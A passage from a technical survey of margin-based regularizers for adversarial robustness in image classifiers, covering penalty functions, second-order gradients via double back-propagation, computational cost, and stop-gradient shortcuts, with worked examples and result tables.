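where $n$ is the number of training examples and $K$ is twice the number of balls of radius $\gamma/2$ needed to cover the input space. A larger $\gamma$ means fewer balls and a smaller gap. Only the smallest margin in the training set enters the formula, so enlarging the others does nothing for the bound.

The theorem gives no useful guarantee here. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, the bound falls below 1, the largest possible gap, only if $K$ is under about 43,000, and covering the space of all 784-pixel images takes vastly more balls than that. The theorem does motivate a focus on small margins, but experiments are needed to show whether that focus helps.

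AMM takes the minimum within each batch, because penalizing only the closest example in the whole training set would leave almost every training step without a regularizer gradient. A correctly classified example contributes only if its perturbation is the shortest for its class in the batch and among the shortest 20% of the whole batch. In a batch of 100 MNIST images, at most ten correctly classified examples can contribute, one per class. Misclassified examples stay in the regularizer, with their sign reversed as before.

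In the two-rectangle experiment, this rule gave boundaries at or near the largest possible margin, even with the linear penalty. Yan and colleagues then compared the options on MNIST, using a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 800 units. The inverse penalty is $R(t) = 1/(1-t)$, which for a correctly classified example means $1/(1 + c\hat\rho)$ and decreases more slowly with distance than the exponential. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the test error, in per cent, over five training runs. Without a regularizer, the error was 1.79 ± 0.06.

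| How the batch is combined | Linear | Inverse | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.26 ± 0.05 | 1.18 ± 0.03 | 0.94 ± 0.02 |
| Minimum | 1.28 ± 0.02 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.90 ± 0.03 |

The averaged linear penalty is the only entry worse than no regularizer. Poorly chosen constants probably don't explain this, because Yan and colleagues ran a separate grid search over $\lambda$, $c$ and $d$ for each entry. The selected $\lambda$ was 1 for both linear penalties and 32 for all the others, which suggests that a linear penalty is tolerable only when $\lambda$ is small.

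Either remedy alone is enough to make the method work, and using both adds little. Switching from the average to the minimum lowers the error by almost a percentage point with the linear penalty but by only 0.04 points with the exponential one. That smaller difference is four images out of 10,000, about the size of the variation between runs. An exponential penalty already concentrates on the closest examples, so taking the minimum changes less. These results come from one small network on an easy dataset, and Yan and colleagues used the minimum with the exponential penalty for all their larger experiments without repeating the comparison there.

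The combination of minimum and linear penalty has a theoretical attraction, since for a linear classifier it leads back to the support vector machine. Suppose the training data are separable, every batch contains the whole training set, and the ordinary classification loss is absent. Minimizing the penalty then means solving

$$\max_{w,b}\; \min_i \; \frac{y_i\,(w^\top x_i + b)}{\|w\|_2}.$$

Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by the same positive number doesn't move the boundary, so we can choose the scale that makes the smallest value of $y_i(w^\top x_i + b)$ equal to 1. The quantity to maximize is then $1/\|w\|_2$, which means minimizing $\|w\|_2$, as the hard-margin support vector machine does. Yan and colleagues include the penalty on $\|w\|_2^2$, which is ordinary weight decay, in their statement of the equivalence. Weight decay can't replace the choice of scale, though, because shrinking $w$ and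 $b$ together leaves the boundary where it was. Taking one minimum per class, as AMM's batch rule does, gives the same direction for $w$ but constrains the boundary's position between the classes less tightly.

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that the average margin is a better indicator of robustness than the minimum margin, and that the two can conflict. In its experiments, the minimum margin kept growing after the training error had reached zero, while the average margin kept shrinking. The paper presents this conflict as something that appears on real datasets, not as a general law. According to Guo and Zhang, the minimum favours accuracy on new data and the average favours adversarial robustness. Yan and colleagues likewise recommend using the minimum with an exponential penalty when the goal is accuracy, and the averaged exponential of *Deep Defense* when the goal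 is robustness.

Part of this division comes from how researchers measure robustness. Guo and Zhang point out that researchers typically report the average perturbation length, and a regularizer that raises the average will do well on that measure. Robust accuracy, the share of examples classified correctly under every perturbation up to a given radius $\epsilon$, depends on how many margins exceed $\epsilon$, and the average can rise without any example crossing that threshold.

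### Penalties that stop at a chosen distance

An exponential penalty fades but never quite reaches zero. A hinge has a definite end. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, penalize a correctly classified example by

$$\max\{0,\; \gamma - \hat\rho\},$$

where $\gamma$ is the margin they want and $\hat\rho$ is the one-step linearized distance. An example beyond $\gamma$ contributes nothing. A misclassified example has a penalty of $\gamma + \hat\rho$, since it has to travel $\hat\rho$ to reach the boundary and then another $\gamma$ on the correct side. Elsayed and colleagues compute a hinge for each rival class and take either the sum or the largest. MMA training also applies a hinge to its estimated margins, but only for correctly classified examples.

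The hinge is linear for distances below $\gamma$, so its gradient with respect to distance is the same at $0.1\gamma$ and $0.9\gamma$. It differs from the failed linear penalty only on examples beyond $\gamma$. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Elsayed and colleagues, the hinge was in effect a linear penalty at the input layer, because few examples can have been that far from the boundary. They tried values of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 for $\gamma$, while the average input-layer distance on test images was about 100 in a run they plotted. Since distances can't be negative, an average of 100 means that at most 2% of them can reach 5,000.

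Even so, training did not collapse. With the full training sets, Elsayed and colleagues' networks matched the accuracy of ordinary training, at about 99.4% on MNIST and about 90% on CIFAR-10. This apparent counterexample to the argument against linear penalties is inconclusive because the methods differ in several other ways. Elsayed and colleagues applied the same $\gamma$ to hidden layers as well, where distances have a different scale. They also clipped the loss at a threshold, kept some cross-entropy in the objective, and treated the size of the input gradient as a constant when updating the weights. Any of these differences could have reduced the penalty's harm, and no experiment isolates their effects.

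Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, combine a cut-off with an exponential. Their method, DyART, uses the penalty

$$h(\rho) = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{\alpha}\,e^{-\alpha \rho} & \text{if } \rho < r_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and applies it only to correctly classified examples, leaving the others to cross-entropy. For this reason, training starts with ten epochs without the penalty, so that there are enough correct examples to work with. Instead of unrolling its attack, DyART uses a formula for the margin's gradient at the nearest boundary point, which a later section explains.

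Xu and colleagues argue that a penalty on the margin should be decreasing and convex, meaning that it falls as the margin grows and flattens out as it falls. Let $v_i$ be the rate at which example $i$'s margin changes during a training step. If the step reduces the total penalty, then

$$\sum_i h'(\rho_i)\, v_i < 0.$$

Since $h$ is decreasing, every $h'(\rho_i)$ is negative, and the condition holds if all the margins grow. But it can also hold when some of them shrink, as long as others grow enough to compensate. Under a linear penalty, an example near the boundary and one far from it have the same slope, so a step that takes 1 unit from the near example and adds 2 to the far one lowers the total penalty. If the penalty is ten times as steep at the near example, the same step raises the total, and the far example would have to gain more than 10 units to make up for the loss. A convex penalty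 therefore still allows a step to shrink the margins of vulnerable examples, but it requires larger gains elsewhere than a linear penalty does.

Such sacrifices happen in practice. Xu and colleagues took a network that had received only ordinary training and applied one step of fixed-radius adversarial training. For 29.2% of the correctly classified examples with $\ell_\infty$ margins below 4/255, the boundary moved closer. With one step of DyART on the same batch, it moved closer for 15.3%. The two methods differ in much more than the shape of a penalty, so this comparison doesn't show that convexity caused the difference.

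With DyART's main CIFAR-10 settings of $\alpha = 3$, $r_0 = 16/255$ and $\lambda = 1000$, the penalty $h$ is almost linear between the boundary and the cut-off $r_0$. Its slope, $-e^{-\alpha\rho}$, changes only from $-1$ at the boundary to $-0.83$ at the cut-off. The drop to zero at $r_0$ produces no gradient, so subtracting a constant from the penalty below $r_0$ to make the two pieces meet would not change training. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this adjusted penalty becomes $r_0 - \rho$, which is the hinge with $\gamma = r_0$.

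Xu and colleagues also ran this limiting case, which allows a direct test of convexity. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with $r_0 = 16/255$ and $\lambda = 1000$. The last three columns give robust accuracy at different $\ell_\infty$ radii under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

| $\alpha$ | Unaltered images | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
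| 0 (hinge) | 85.10 | 71.67 | 54.78 | 21.55 |
| 3 | 85.55 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 20.79 |
| 8 | 86.36 | 72.29 | 53.93 | 20.08 |

More convexity improves accuracy on unaltered images and at small radii, and reduces it at large radii. This is expected, because a steeper exponential puts more weight on small margins and less on examples near the cut-off. At 8/255, the radius for which Xu and colleagues tuned their settings, the hinge does as well as $\alpha = 3$. Moving the cut-off has a larger effect than changing the convexity. With the hinge, raising $r_0$ from 16/255 to 20/255 lowers accuracy by 2.9 points on unaltered images and raises it by 3.3 points at 16/255.

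Convexity helps more clearly on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images. With $r_0 = 32/255$ and $\lambda = 500$, switching from the hinge to the exponential with $\alpha = 5$ raised accuracy on unaltered images from 46.2% to 49.7%. Robust accuracy stayed at 18.0% at 8/255 but fell from 6.3% to 5.7% at 16/255. The exponential's slope changes more over the wider cut-off, and at $r_0$ it is only 53% of its value at the boundary. Xu and colleagues describe the best choice of penalty function as an open problem.

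## Differentiating through the attack: second-order gradients and their cost

The estimated margin contains an input gradient, so its derivative with respect to the weights contains second derivatives of the network. Training uses these without building the Hessian, the full matrix of second derivatives, which is far too large to compute. Later papers often mistakenly conclude that the method needs this matrix. Most of the extra computation comes from repeating the attack's steps and from computing a gradient for every competing class.

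### The weight gradient of a single step

For a correctly classified example, one DeepFool step gives the estimate $\hat\rho = f/\|g\|_2$, where $g = \nabla_x f$ is the input gradient. Both $f$ and $g$ depend on the weights $\theta$, so the quotient rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \hat\rho = \frac{\nabla_\theta f}{\|g\|_2} - \frac{f}{\|g\|_2^2}\,\nabla_\theta \|g\|_2 .$$

Let $M$ be the mixed second derivative, a matrix with one row per pixel and one column per weight, whose entries are $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\,\partial\theta_j$. Differentiating the norm gives $\nabla_\theta\|g\|_2 = M^\top g/\|g\|_2$, and therefore

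$$\nabla_\theta \hat\rho = \underbrace{\frac{\nabla_\theta f}{\|g\|_2}}_{\text{score term}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{f}{\|g\|_2^3}\,M^\top g}_{\text{slope term}} .$$

The score term contains the ordinary weight gradient of $f$ and accounts for changes in the true class's lead. The slope term accounts for changes in how steeply that lead falls as the input moves.

We can check the formula on the circle example, $f(x) = a(\|x\|_2^2 - b)$ with $a = b = 1$. At $x = (2,0)$ the logit margin is 3 and the input gradient is $(4, 0)$. For the scale $a$, the score term is $3/4$ and the slope term is $\frac{3}{64}\cdot 16 = 3/4$. The two terms cancel, as they should, because changing $a$ rescales the scores without moving the boundary. For $b$, the score term is $-1/4$ and the slope term is zero, since the input gradient doesn't depend on $b$.

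For other norms, $\|g\|_*$ replaces $\|g\|_2$, and the slope term becomes $\frac{f}{\|g\|_*^2} M^\top v$. Here $v$ is the unit-norm vector that attains the maximum in the definition of the dual norm. It is $g/\|g\|_2$ for the $\ell_2$ norm and $\operatorname{sign}(g)$ for $\ell_\infty$.

### Back-propagating twice

Even for a small network, $M$ is large. The fully connected MNIST network in *Deep Defense* has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 500 and 150 units, and ten outputs, which makes 469,160 weights and biases. Its $M$ has about 368 million entries for every image. But the slope term needs only the product $M^\top v$, which has one entry per weight, and this product is itself a gradient:

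$$M^\top v = \nabla_\theta\,(v^\top g) \quad\text{with } v \text{ held constant.}$$

Since $v^\top g$ is a single number, back-propagation can compute its weight gradient in the usual way. In practice, one training step for a one-step penalty runs as follows:

1. Run the network forward on $x$ to get the scores and $f$.
2. Back-propagate from $f$ to the input to get $g$, and keep a record of every operation on the way.
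3. Compute $f/\|g\|_2$ and the penalty.
4. Back-propagate from the penalty to the weights, through everything in the first three steps.

The last step produces the score term and the slope term together. Drucker and LeCun introduced this technique, double back-propagation, in 1991 to penalize large input gradients and improve accuracy on new data. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) describes it as ordinary back-propagation through a network twice as deep, consisting of the original forward pass followed by the original backward pass.

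Etmann also counts how many times training applies a layer's linear map or its transpose, usually the slowest operation in a network. Ordinary training of an $L$-layer network takes $2L-1$ applications. Adding a penalty on an input gradient raises this to $5L-2$ in general, or to $4L-1$ if the hidden units are ReLUs and the penalty uses the logits. For 20 layers, the counts are 39, 98 and 79, so a training step with the penalty takes about two to two and a half times as much computation. The $f$ in the numerator of $\hat\rho$ adds almost no computation, because its gradient can share a backward pass with the cross-entropy loss.

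This is hard to reconcile with later descriptions of the one-step penalty of Elsayed and colleagues. Xu and colleagues call it "computationally prohibitive since it requires computing the Hessian of the classifier", and Brooks and colleagues repeated the point in 2025. Building a Hessian would indeed be prohibitive. *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert* (2026) notes that a billion-parameter model's Hessian would have a quintillion entries, but that Pearlmutter's algorithm computes the product of a Hessian and a vector without forming the matrix. Double back-propagation computes $M^\top v$ in much the same way.

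The criticism has some basis, because Elsayed and colleagues found on MNIST that the mixed second derivatives significantly increased GPU memory use. They therefore left the slope term out of training, so their published method computes neither a Hessian nor a Hessian-vector product.

### Several unrolled steps

With more than one step, the weights also affect the point from which each later step starts. Write $x_0 = x$ and $x_{i+1} = x_i + r_i$, where $r_i$ is the DeepFool step at $x_i$, and let $D_i$ be the derivative of $x_i$ with respect to the weights. The original image doesn't depend on the weights, so $D_0 = 0$, and after that

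$$D_{i+1} = \Big(I + \frac{\partial r_i}{\partial x_i}\Big) D_i + \frac{\partial r_i}{\partial \theta}.$$

The last term is the direct effect of the weights on the current step. The other term carries forward their effect on all earlier steps. It involves the derivative of the input gradient with respect to the input, a matrix with one row and one column per pixel. Back-propagation again uses only matrix-vector products. It runs from the last step to the first, so the record of each step has to stay in memory until the backward pass reaches it, and memory use grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

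On the circle, each step moves a point at distance $s_i$ from the origin to distance $s_{i+1} = \frac12(s_i + b/s_i)$. The true distance to the boundary is $2 - \sqrt b$, and its derivative with respect to $b$ is $-0.5$ at $b = 1$. Differentiating the unrolled steps gives the following.

| Steps | Estimated distance | Direct effect of $b$ on the last step | Effect through earlier steps | Derivative of the estimate |
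|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.250 | 0 | −0.250 |
| 2 | 0.975 | −0.400 | −0.045 | −0.445 |
| 3 | 0.9997 | −0.488 | −0.011 | −0.499 |

The derivative takes more steps to become accurate than the distance. After one step, the distance is 25% too short and the derivative is half its true size. After two steps, the errors are 2.5% for the distance and 11% for the derivative. An estimate that looks good enough to measure robustness can therefore still produce a weak gradient for training.

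The derivative also needs the chain rule, because each step's starting point depends on the earlier steps. Treating the starting points as constants and adding up the three direct effects would give $-1.14$, more than twice the true value. When $b$ grows, the circle expands and the first step gets shorter, but the second step then starts farther out and has farther to go, which partly compensates for the shorter first step.

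In this example, the influence of earlier steps fades near the boundary, but with many pixels only part of it fades. At a boundary point, the matrix $I + \partial r_i/\partial x_i$ removes any movement along the input gradient and leaves movement perpendicular to it unchanged. If the perturbation is parallel to the gradient there, as it is at the closest boundary point, the earlier steps have no effect on the derivative of its length. But on deeper networks such as ResNet-18, DeepFool's perturbation is far from parallel to that gradient, so the earlier steps can still affect the derivative substantially. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) proves that for smooth functions the derivative of the exact margin needs only first derivatives at the closest boundary point, a result that the next section uses.

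### Which second derivatives survive in a ReLU network

Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is made of linear pieces, so one might expect all its second derivatives to vanish. The two-layer network that Yan and colleagues use to explain *Deep Defense* shows why they don't:

$$f(x) = w_1^\top \max(W_0^\top x + b_0,\, 0) + b_1, \qquad g = W_0\,(m \odot w_1).$$

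The vector $m$ has a 1 for each hidden unit that is active at $x$ and a 0 for each inactive one. A small enough change to $x$ leaves $m$ unchanged, and $x$ appears nowhere else in the formula for $g$. The derivative of the input gradient $g$ with respect to $x$ is therefore zero almost everywhere, as are its derivatives with respect to the biases $b_0$ and $b_1$. But $g$ depends explicitly on $W_0$ and $w_1$, so the columns of $M$ for those weights are generally nonzero, and the slope term remains.

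Etmann shows that this pattern holds in deeper ReLU networks. Within a linear piece, the input gradient depends on the weights of each layer but not on the input or the biases. He points out that training on such a penalty would fail immediately if the gradient were constant in the weights too. Because the gradient's derivatives with respect to the input and the biases are zero, one of the backward sweeps is unnecessary, which lowers his count to $4L-1$ operations.

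In an unrolled attack, each step still affects the next, because moving the input changes $f$ even where $g$ is constant. Take a single input and the function

$$f(x) = \max(x, 0) + w\max(x-1, 0) - 0.5$$

with $w = 2$. At $x = 2$ the score lead is 3.5 and the slope is $1 + w = 3$, so the first step has length 1.17. Its derivative with respect to $w$ has a score term of 0.333 and a slope term of 0.389, which leaves $-0.056$. The true derivative is zero, because the boundary lies at $x = 0.5$, where the unit with weight $w$ is inactive. The second step starts at $x = 0.83$, where that unit is already inactive, and lands exactly on 0.5. Differentiating both steps gives a derivative of exactly zero.

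These derivatives are taken inside a linear piece, so they miss the jump in the input gradient when a change in the weights switches a unit on or off. Etmann argues that averaging over a batch smooths out many such jumps, and illustrates this with a tiny network fitted to a sine curve. That example is weak evidence for large classifiers, although Yan and colleagues did train ReLU networks on ImageNet with a penalty of this kind. Networks with smooth activation functions have no such jumps, but they keep all the second derivatives and need the extra backward sweep.

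### From a reverse network to automatic differentiation

In 2018 Yan and colleagues computed the input gradient with a second, "reverse" network, which performs the classifier's backward pass as an ordinary forward pass. Each layer has a counterpart that shares its weights. A fully connected layer becomes its transpose, a convolution becomes a deconvolution, and a ReLU layer becomes a mask that lets through only the units that were active. The classifier, its reverse, and operations for the division and rescaling form the attack module, which repeats for each DeepFool step. A single ordinary back-propagation through the chain of modules gives the weight gradient.

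This construction works only if each reverse layer reproduces the true backward pass exactly, and max-pooling caused problems. A max-pooling layer slides a window over its input and, at each position, outputs the largest value in the window. Suppose the input is 1, 5, 2 and the windows are (1, 5) and (5, 2). Both outputs come from the 5, so the backward pass adds the derivatives from both windows. If these are 0.3 and 0.4, the derivative at the 5 is 0.7.

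According to Yan and colleagues, the unpooling layers in TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras kept the value from only one window, which would give 0.3 or 0.4. The error occurs only if the windows overlap, as they do in AlexNet and ResNet-18. It can accumulate across layers, especially in deep networks, until the result is very different from the real DeepFool perturbation. Yan and colleagues released a patch for it with their code.

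For *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*, Yan and colleagues kept the same mathematics but switched to PyTorch's automatic differentiation, which records the actual backward pass and differentiates it. This eliminated the separate reverse layers and the source of error they introduced.

### Counting passes and measuring time

If DeepFool considers $m$ rival classes at each step, a step takes one forward pass and $m$ backward passes to find the nearest rival. Only that rival's gradient needs to be differentiated again, because a small change in the weights normally leaves the choice of rival unchanged. This takes roughly two more passes, one through the recorded backward pass and one through the forward pass. The total for $u$ steps is about $u(m+3)$ passes, compared with two for an ordinary training step.

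| Rival classes considered | 1 step | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| 9 (all rivals on MNIST or CIFAR-10) | 12 | 36 | 72 |
| 999 (all rivals on ImageNet) | 1,002 | 3,006 | 6,012 |

With nine rival classes, choosing the nearest boundary takes most of the computation, and second derivatives take only a sixth. Elsayed and colleagues used all nine on the two smaller datasets but only the highest-scoring one on ImageNet, where adding more increased computation without improving the results.

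In the 2019 paper, an epoch (one pass through the training data) with AMM usually took 6 to 14 times as long as with ordinary training and required 2 to 4 times as much GPU memory, depending on the network. The slowdown roughly matches the count of passes through the network. On small datasets, DeepFool typically converges in one to three steps, which with nine rival classes means 12 to 36 passes, or 6 to 18 times the ordinary number. This count is approximate because it leaves out the work of computing the weight gradients.

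For large problems, Yan and colleagues recommend training a network normally, then fine-tuning it with the regularizer, which takes far fewer epochs. In *Deep Defense*, they fine-tuned AlexNet on ImageNet for ten epochs and ResNet-18 for one. With AMM, they allowed up to ten epochs for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Each regularized epoch takes 6 to 14 times as long as an ordinary one, so ten take as long as 60 to 140 ordinary epochs, which is comparable to training a ResNet on ImageNet from scratch. Fine-tuning can also take much longer than this. On CIFAR-10, the AMM schedule for pre-trained ResNets ran for up to 400 epochs, which would take as long as at least 2,400 ordinary ones.

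### Cheaper ways to get the slope term

A finite difference can replace double back-propagation. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, used one to penalize the input gradient of the loss. Applied to the logit margin, the idea is to take a short step of length $h$ in the direction $v$ and measure how much $f$ changes:

$$\|g\|_* \approx \frac{f(x + h v) - f(x)}{h}, \qquad \nabla_\theta\|g\|_* \approx \frac{\nabla_\theta f(x+hv) - \nabla_\theta f(x)}{h}.$$

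The training code first finds $v$ with an ordinary backward pass and then treats it as a constant. This adds no error, because $v$ already maximizes $v^\top g$ among unit vectors, so a small change in $v$ has no first-order effect on the product. The only error comes from the size of $h$. In the circle example, the exact derivative of $\|g\|_2$ with respect to $a$ is 4, and the finite difference with $h = 0.01$ gives 4.01. In a ReLU network, the result is exact if both points lie in the same linear piece. If they don't, the difference measures the average slope between them, which Finlay and Oberman consider an advantage because it also discourages rapid changes in the gradient.

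Finlay and Oberman found finite differences about 10% faster than double back-propagation on networks sized for MNIST and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on ImageNet with double back-propagation in the same year, so Finlay and Oberman overstate the case when they describe it as unable to scale to large networks. Finlay and Oberman's ImageNet training took 33 to 34 hours with finite differences, against 20 hours without a penalty. The savings from finite differences apply to a penalty on a single gradient. An unrolled attack would need a finite difference at every step and would still have to compute the gradients for the rival classes.

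*Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (2022) makes a similar comparison for penalties on the weight gradient. Computing the gradient of such a penalty by double back-propagation takes $9L-5$ matrix multiplications, while a finite difference takes two ordinary gradient computations, which together use about a third fewer multiplications for a deep network.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) cites second-order input gradients as a reason why testing explanations based on input gradients takes so much computation. *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) avoids double back-propagation by accumulating each layer's derivatives during the forward pass, and reports that this takes computation on the order of a standard forward pass. That can't hold for a full set of derivatives on images, because each input value needs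 its own column of derivatives, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. A perturbation regularizer, however, needs only the slope in the direction $v$. Forward accumulation can compute this with roughly the computation of an extra forward pass, and ordinary back-propagation then gives the slope's weight gradient.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) trains for robustness without differentiating with respect to the input. It replaces the sequence of attack steps with one weight-gradient computation over a forward pass that requires more compute. Overall, it uses less compute than PGD training with three or more steps. Its experiments cover only MNIST, and it trains against a preset perturbation budget, so it doesn't supply the distance that a perturbation regularizer penalizes.

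## Stop-gradient shortcuts and gradients taken at the boundary

Only the slope term of the margin's gradient needs second derivatives, so the simplest way to save computation is to drop that term. Elsayed and colleagues did this, but their shortcut rewards a network for raising its scores even when the decision boundary doesn't move. A later approach also avoids second derivatives but takes the gradient at the boundary point instead of at the training example. This removes the error if an attack can find the boundary point.

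### Holding the denominator constant

Elsayed and colleagues recompute both parts of the linearized distance $\hat\rho = f/\|g\|_*$ in every forward pass. During back-propagation, however, they treat $\|g\|_*$ as a constant, which programmers call a stop-gradient. Only the score term is left:

$$\nabla_\theta \hat\rho \;\approx\; \frac{\nabla_\theta f}{\|g\|_*}, \qquad \text{which omits} \quad -\,\hat\rho\;\frac{\nabla_\theta \|g\|_*}{\|g\|_*}.$$

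The omitted part is the estimated distance times the relative change in the slope, so the error is small for examples near the boundary and tends to grow with distance.

In the circle example, $f(x) = a(\|x\|_2^2 - b)$ with $a = b = 1$, the estimated distance at the point $(2,0)$ is $3/4$. The shortcut leaves the derivative of this estimate with respect to $b$ unchanged, but makes the derivative with respect to the scale $a$ equal to $0.75/a$ instead of zero.

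Suppose we train to increase the distance with a step size of 0.1. The first step raises $a$ to 1.075 and $f$ to 3.225. The distance would be 0.81 if the denominator stayed at 4, but the next forward pass recomputes the denominator as 4.3, which returns the distance to 0.75. The next step also raises $a$ without changing the distance. Growth slows as $a$ gets larger but never stops. $a$ doubles after about 20 steps and reaches 10 after about 660. Growth would hardly slow with RMSProp, which Elsayed and colleagues used for their MNIST margin models, because RMSProp divides each weight's gradient by the recent size of that gradient.

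The same thing happens in any network with a linear last layer. Multiplying that layer's weights and biases by 1.01 raises $f$ by 1%, and the shortcut treats this as a 1% increase in distance. Misclassified examples have negative signed distances and push the scores down, but the overall push is upward because a network normally classifies most of its training examples correctly. Weight decay and the cross-entropy loss on misclassified examples can limit the growth. Elsayed and colleagues note in an appendix that rescaling a linear classifier leaves its distances unchanged. Their forward pass computes the same distance after rescaling, but the shortcut's gradient is calculated as if the distance had changed.

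The size of this false reward depends on the penalty function. With a linear penalty, or a hinge below its threshold, the reward is proportional to the distance $\hat\rho$, so the examples farthest from the boundary contribute most. With an exponential penalty $e^{-c\hat\rho}$, the reward is proportional to $c\hat\rho\,e^{-c\hat\rho}$, which is zero on the boundary, largest at a distance of $1/c$, and negligible far away.

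The shortcut also falsely rewards some changes other than scaling. In the earlier one-dimensional ReLU example, changing the weight $w$ doesn't move the boundary, but the shortcut gives a derivative of $+0.333$, compared with $-0.056$ when the slope term is included.

### Conflicting results on MNIST

With the shortcut, training took 20% to 60% longer than ordinary cross-entropy training on the same GPU. On ImageNet, where Elsayed and colleagues considered only one rival class, each step took about 1.6 times as long, which is roughly the increase from one extra backward pass. They compared training with and without the shortcut on MNIST and found a "minimal difference in accuracy", but gave no figures.

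Yan and colleagues trained a fully connected network with their AMM regularizer on the same dataset and found that blocking the gradient through $\nabla_x f$, instead of using the full gradient, made a substantial difference. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the test error over five runs.

| Training | Test error (%) |
|---|---|
| No regularizer | 1.79 ± 0.06 |
| AMM without second-order gradients | 1.46 ± 0.04 |
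| AMM with second-order gradients | 0.90 ± 0.03 |

On MNIST's 10,000 test images, the baseline makes 179 mistakes, the stop-gradient version 146 and the full-gradient version 90. The shortcut kept a little over a third of the improvement, and the difference between the two regularized versions is far larger than the variation between runs. Yan and colleagues argue that blocking the gradient makes the regularizer enlarge a normalized score instead of a distance.

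The two comparisons differ in several ways:

| | Elsayed and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | two convolutional and two fully connected hidden layers | two fully connected hidden layers of 800 units |
| Error without the regularizer | 0.6% | 1.79% |
| Distances penalized | at the input only, or at all hidden layers and the output | at the input only |
| Attack steps | one | up to six |
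| Penalty | hinge with $\gamma$ of 200 or 1,000 | exponential, on the smallest margins in each batch |

Elsayed and colleagues' network was unlikely to show a difference, because the margin loss only matched the accuracy of cross-entropy. If adding the regularizer doesn't change the accuracy, altering its gradient probably won't either. The margin loss did help in harder conditions. When 80% of the training labels were wrong, it raised accuracy from 93.9% to 96.4%, but Elsayed and colleagues don't report whether the shortcut made a difference there.

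The choice of layers may also have hidden the shortcut's effect. At the output layer, the representation is the list of scores itself, so the gradient of $z_y - z_k$ has one entry of $+1$, one of $-1$ and zeros elsewhere. Its norm is constant, so the shortcut is exact there, and the distance is the score lead divided by a fixed number. A loss that includes the output layer therefore rewards larger scores even with the full gradient, and the shortcut's added reward for larger scores matters less. Elsayed and colleagues found that penalizing all layers worked better than penalizing the input alone, but they don't specify which version they used to test the shortcut.

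Yan and colleagues' settings, by contrast, may have made the bias especially large. They used $c = 2$, for which the false reward peaks at a distance of 0.5. The average margin of their unregularized network was 0.76, and the regularizer selects examples with smaller margins than most, so many of the selected examples were probably near that peak, at least early in training. Tuning may also explain part of the gap. Yan and colleagues searched for the best $\lambda$, $c$ and $d$ for each penalty function and each way of combining a batch, but they mention no separate search for the version without second-order gradients.

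They also implemented Elsayed and colleagues' method, with a single step and a threshold. Its error was higher than the 1.46% of their own multi-step version without second-order gradients. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shortcut, because the penalty and the number of steps also differed.

Yan and colleagues' result is the stronger evidence because they report figures from repeated runs. It shows that the slope term can affect accuracy when the penalty applies only to input-space distances. Neither group reports how the shortcut changes robustness to attack, which a regularizer that raises scores instead of distances should harm most.

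### The shortcut in an attack with several steps

With several unrolled steps, the effect of the shortcut depends on what the code holds constant. The code can hold only the input gradients constant and still differentiate through each step's starting point, which needs no second derivatives, or it can hold the starting points constant too. The table gives the resulting derivatives for the circle, where the correct values are 0 for $a$ and $-0.5$ for $b$.

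| Steps | $a$, only gradients constant | $b$, only gradients constant | $a$, starting points also constant | $b$, starting points also constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | −0.250 | 0.750 | −0.250 |
| 2 | 0.225 | −0.400 | 0.975 | −0.650 |
| 3 | 0.025 | −0.488 | 1.000 | −1.138 |

If only the gradients are treated as constants, the false reward for raising $a$ shrinks to the length of the last step, and the derivative for $b$ approaches its correct value. Under this shortcut, a larger $a$ makes the first step longer, but the second step then starts closer to the boundary and is shorter, which cancels the first step's error. If the starting points are also treated as constants, the errors add up instead of canceling.

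Yan and colleagues write that they blocked the gradient through $\nabla_x f$ "by treating the entries of $\Delta_{\mathbf{x}}$ as constants", where $\Delta_{\mathbf{x}}$ is the perturbation. If all of $\Delta_{\mathbf{x}}$ were constant, the regularizer would have no gradient, so they must have treated only part of it as constant. It is unclear from their description whether they differentiated through the starting points. If they did not, the comparison overstates how much a multi-step attack needs second derivatives.

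The error cancels this completely only because all the steps on the circle lie on one line. On deep networks, part of the error can remain.

### The exact gradient at the boundary

With only the gradients held constant, the three-step derivative is close to correct because the last step starts almost on the boundary. In the limit, the result is exact. Let $\hat x$ be the boundary point closest to $x$, and let $\hat g = \nabla_x f(\hat x)$ be the input gradient there. The slope term contains $f$ as a factor, and $f(\hat x) = 0$, so the slope term vanishes:

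$$\nabla_\theta\, \rho(x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta f(\hat x)}{\|\hat g\|_*}$$

This expression is the same as the shortcut's but evaluated at a different point. It gives the gradient of the true margin rather than of a linear estimate.

A short derivation for the $\ell_2$ norm shows why first derivatives are enough. When the weights change, the boundary moves, and $\hat x$ moves with it so that $f(\hat x(\theta), \theta)$ stays at zero. For a small change $d\theta$ in the weights and the resulting movement $d\hat x$, this requires

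$$\hat g^\top d\hat x + \nabla_\theta f(\hat x)^\top d\theta = 0.$$

The margin is $\|\hat x - x\|_2$, which changes by $u^\top d\hat x$, where $u$ is the unit vector from $x$ to $\hat x$. The shortest path meets the boundary at a right angle, and $f$ falls along it, so $u = -\hat g/\|\hat g\|_2$. Therefore

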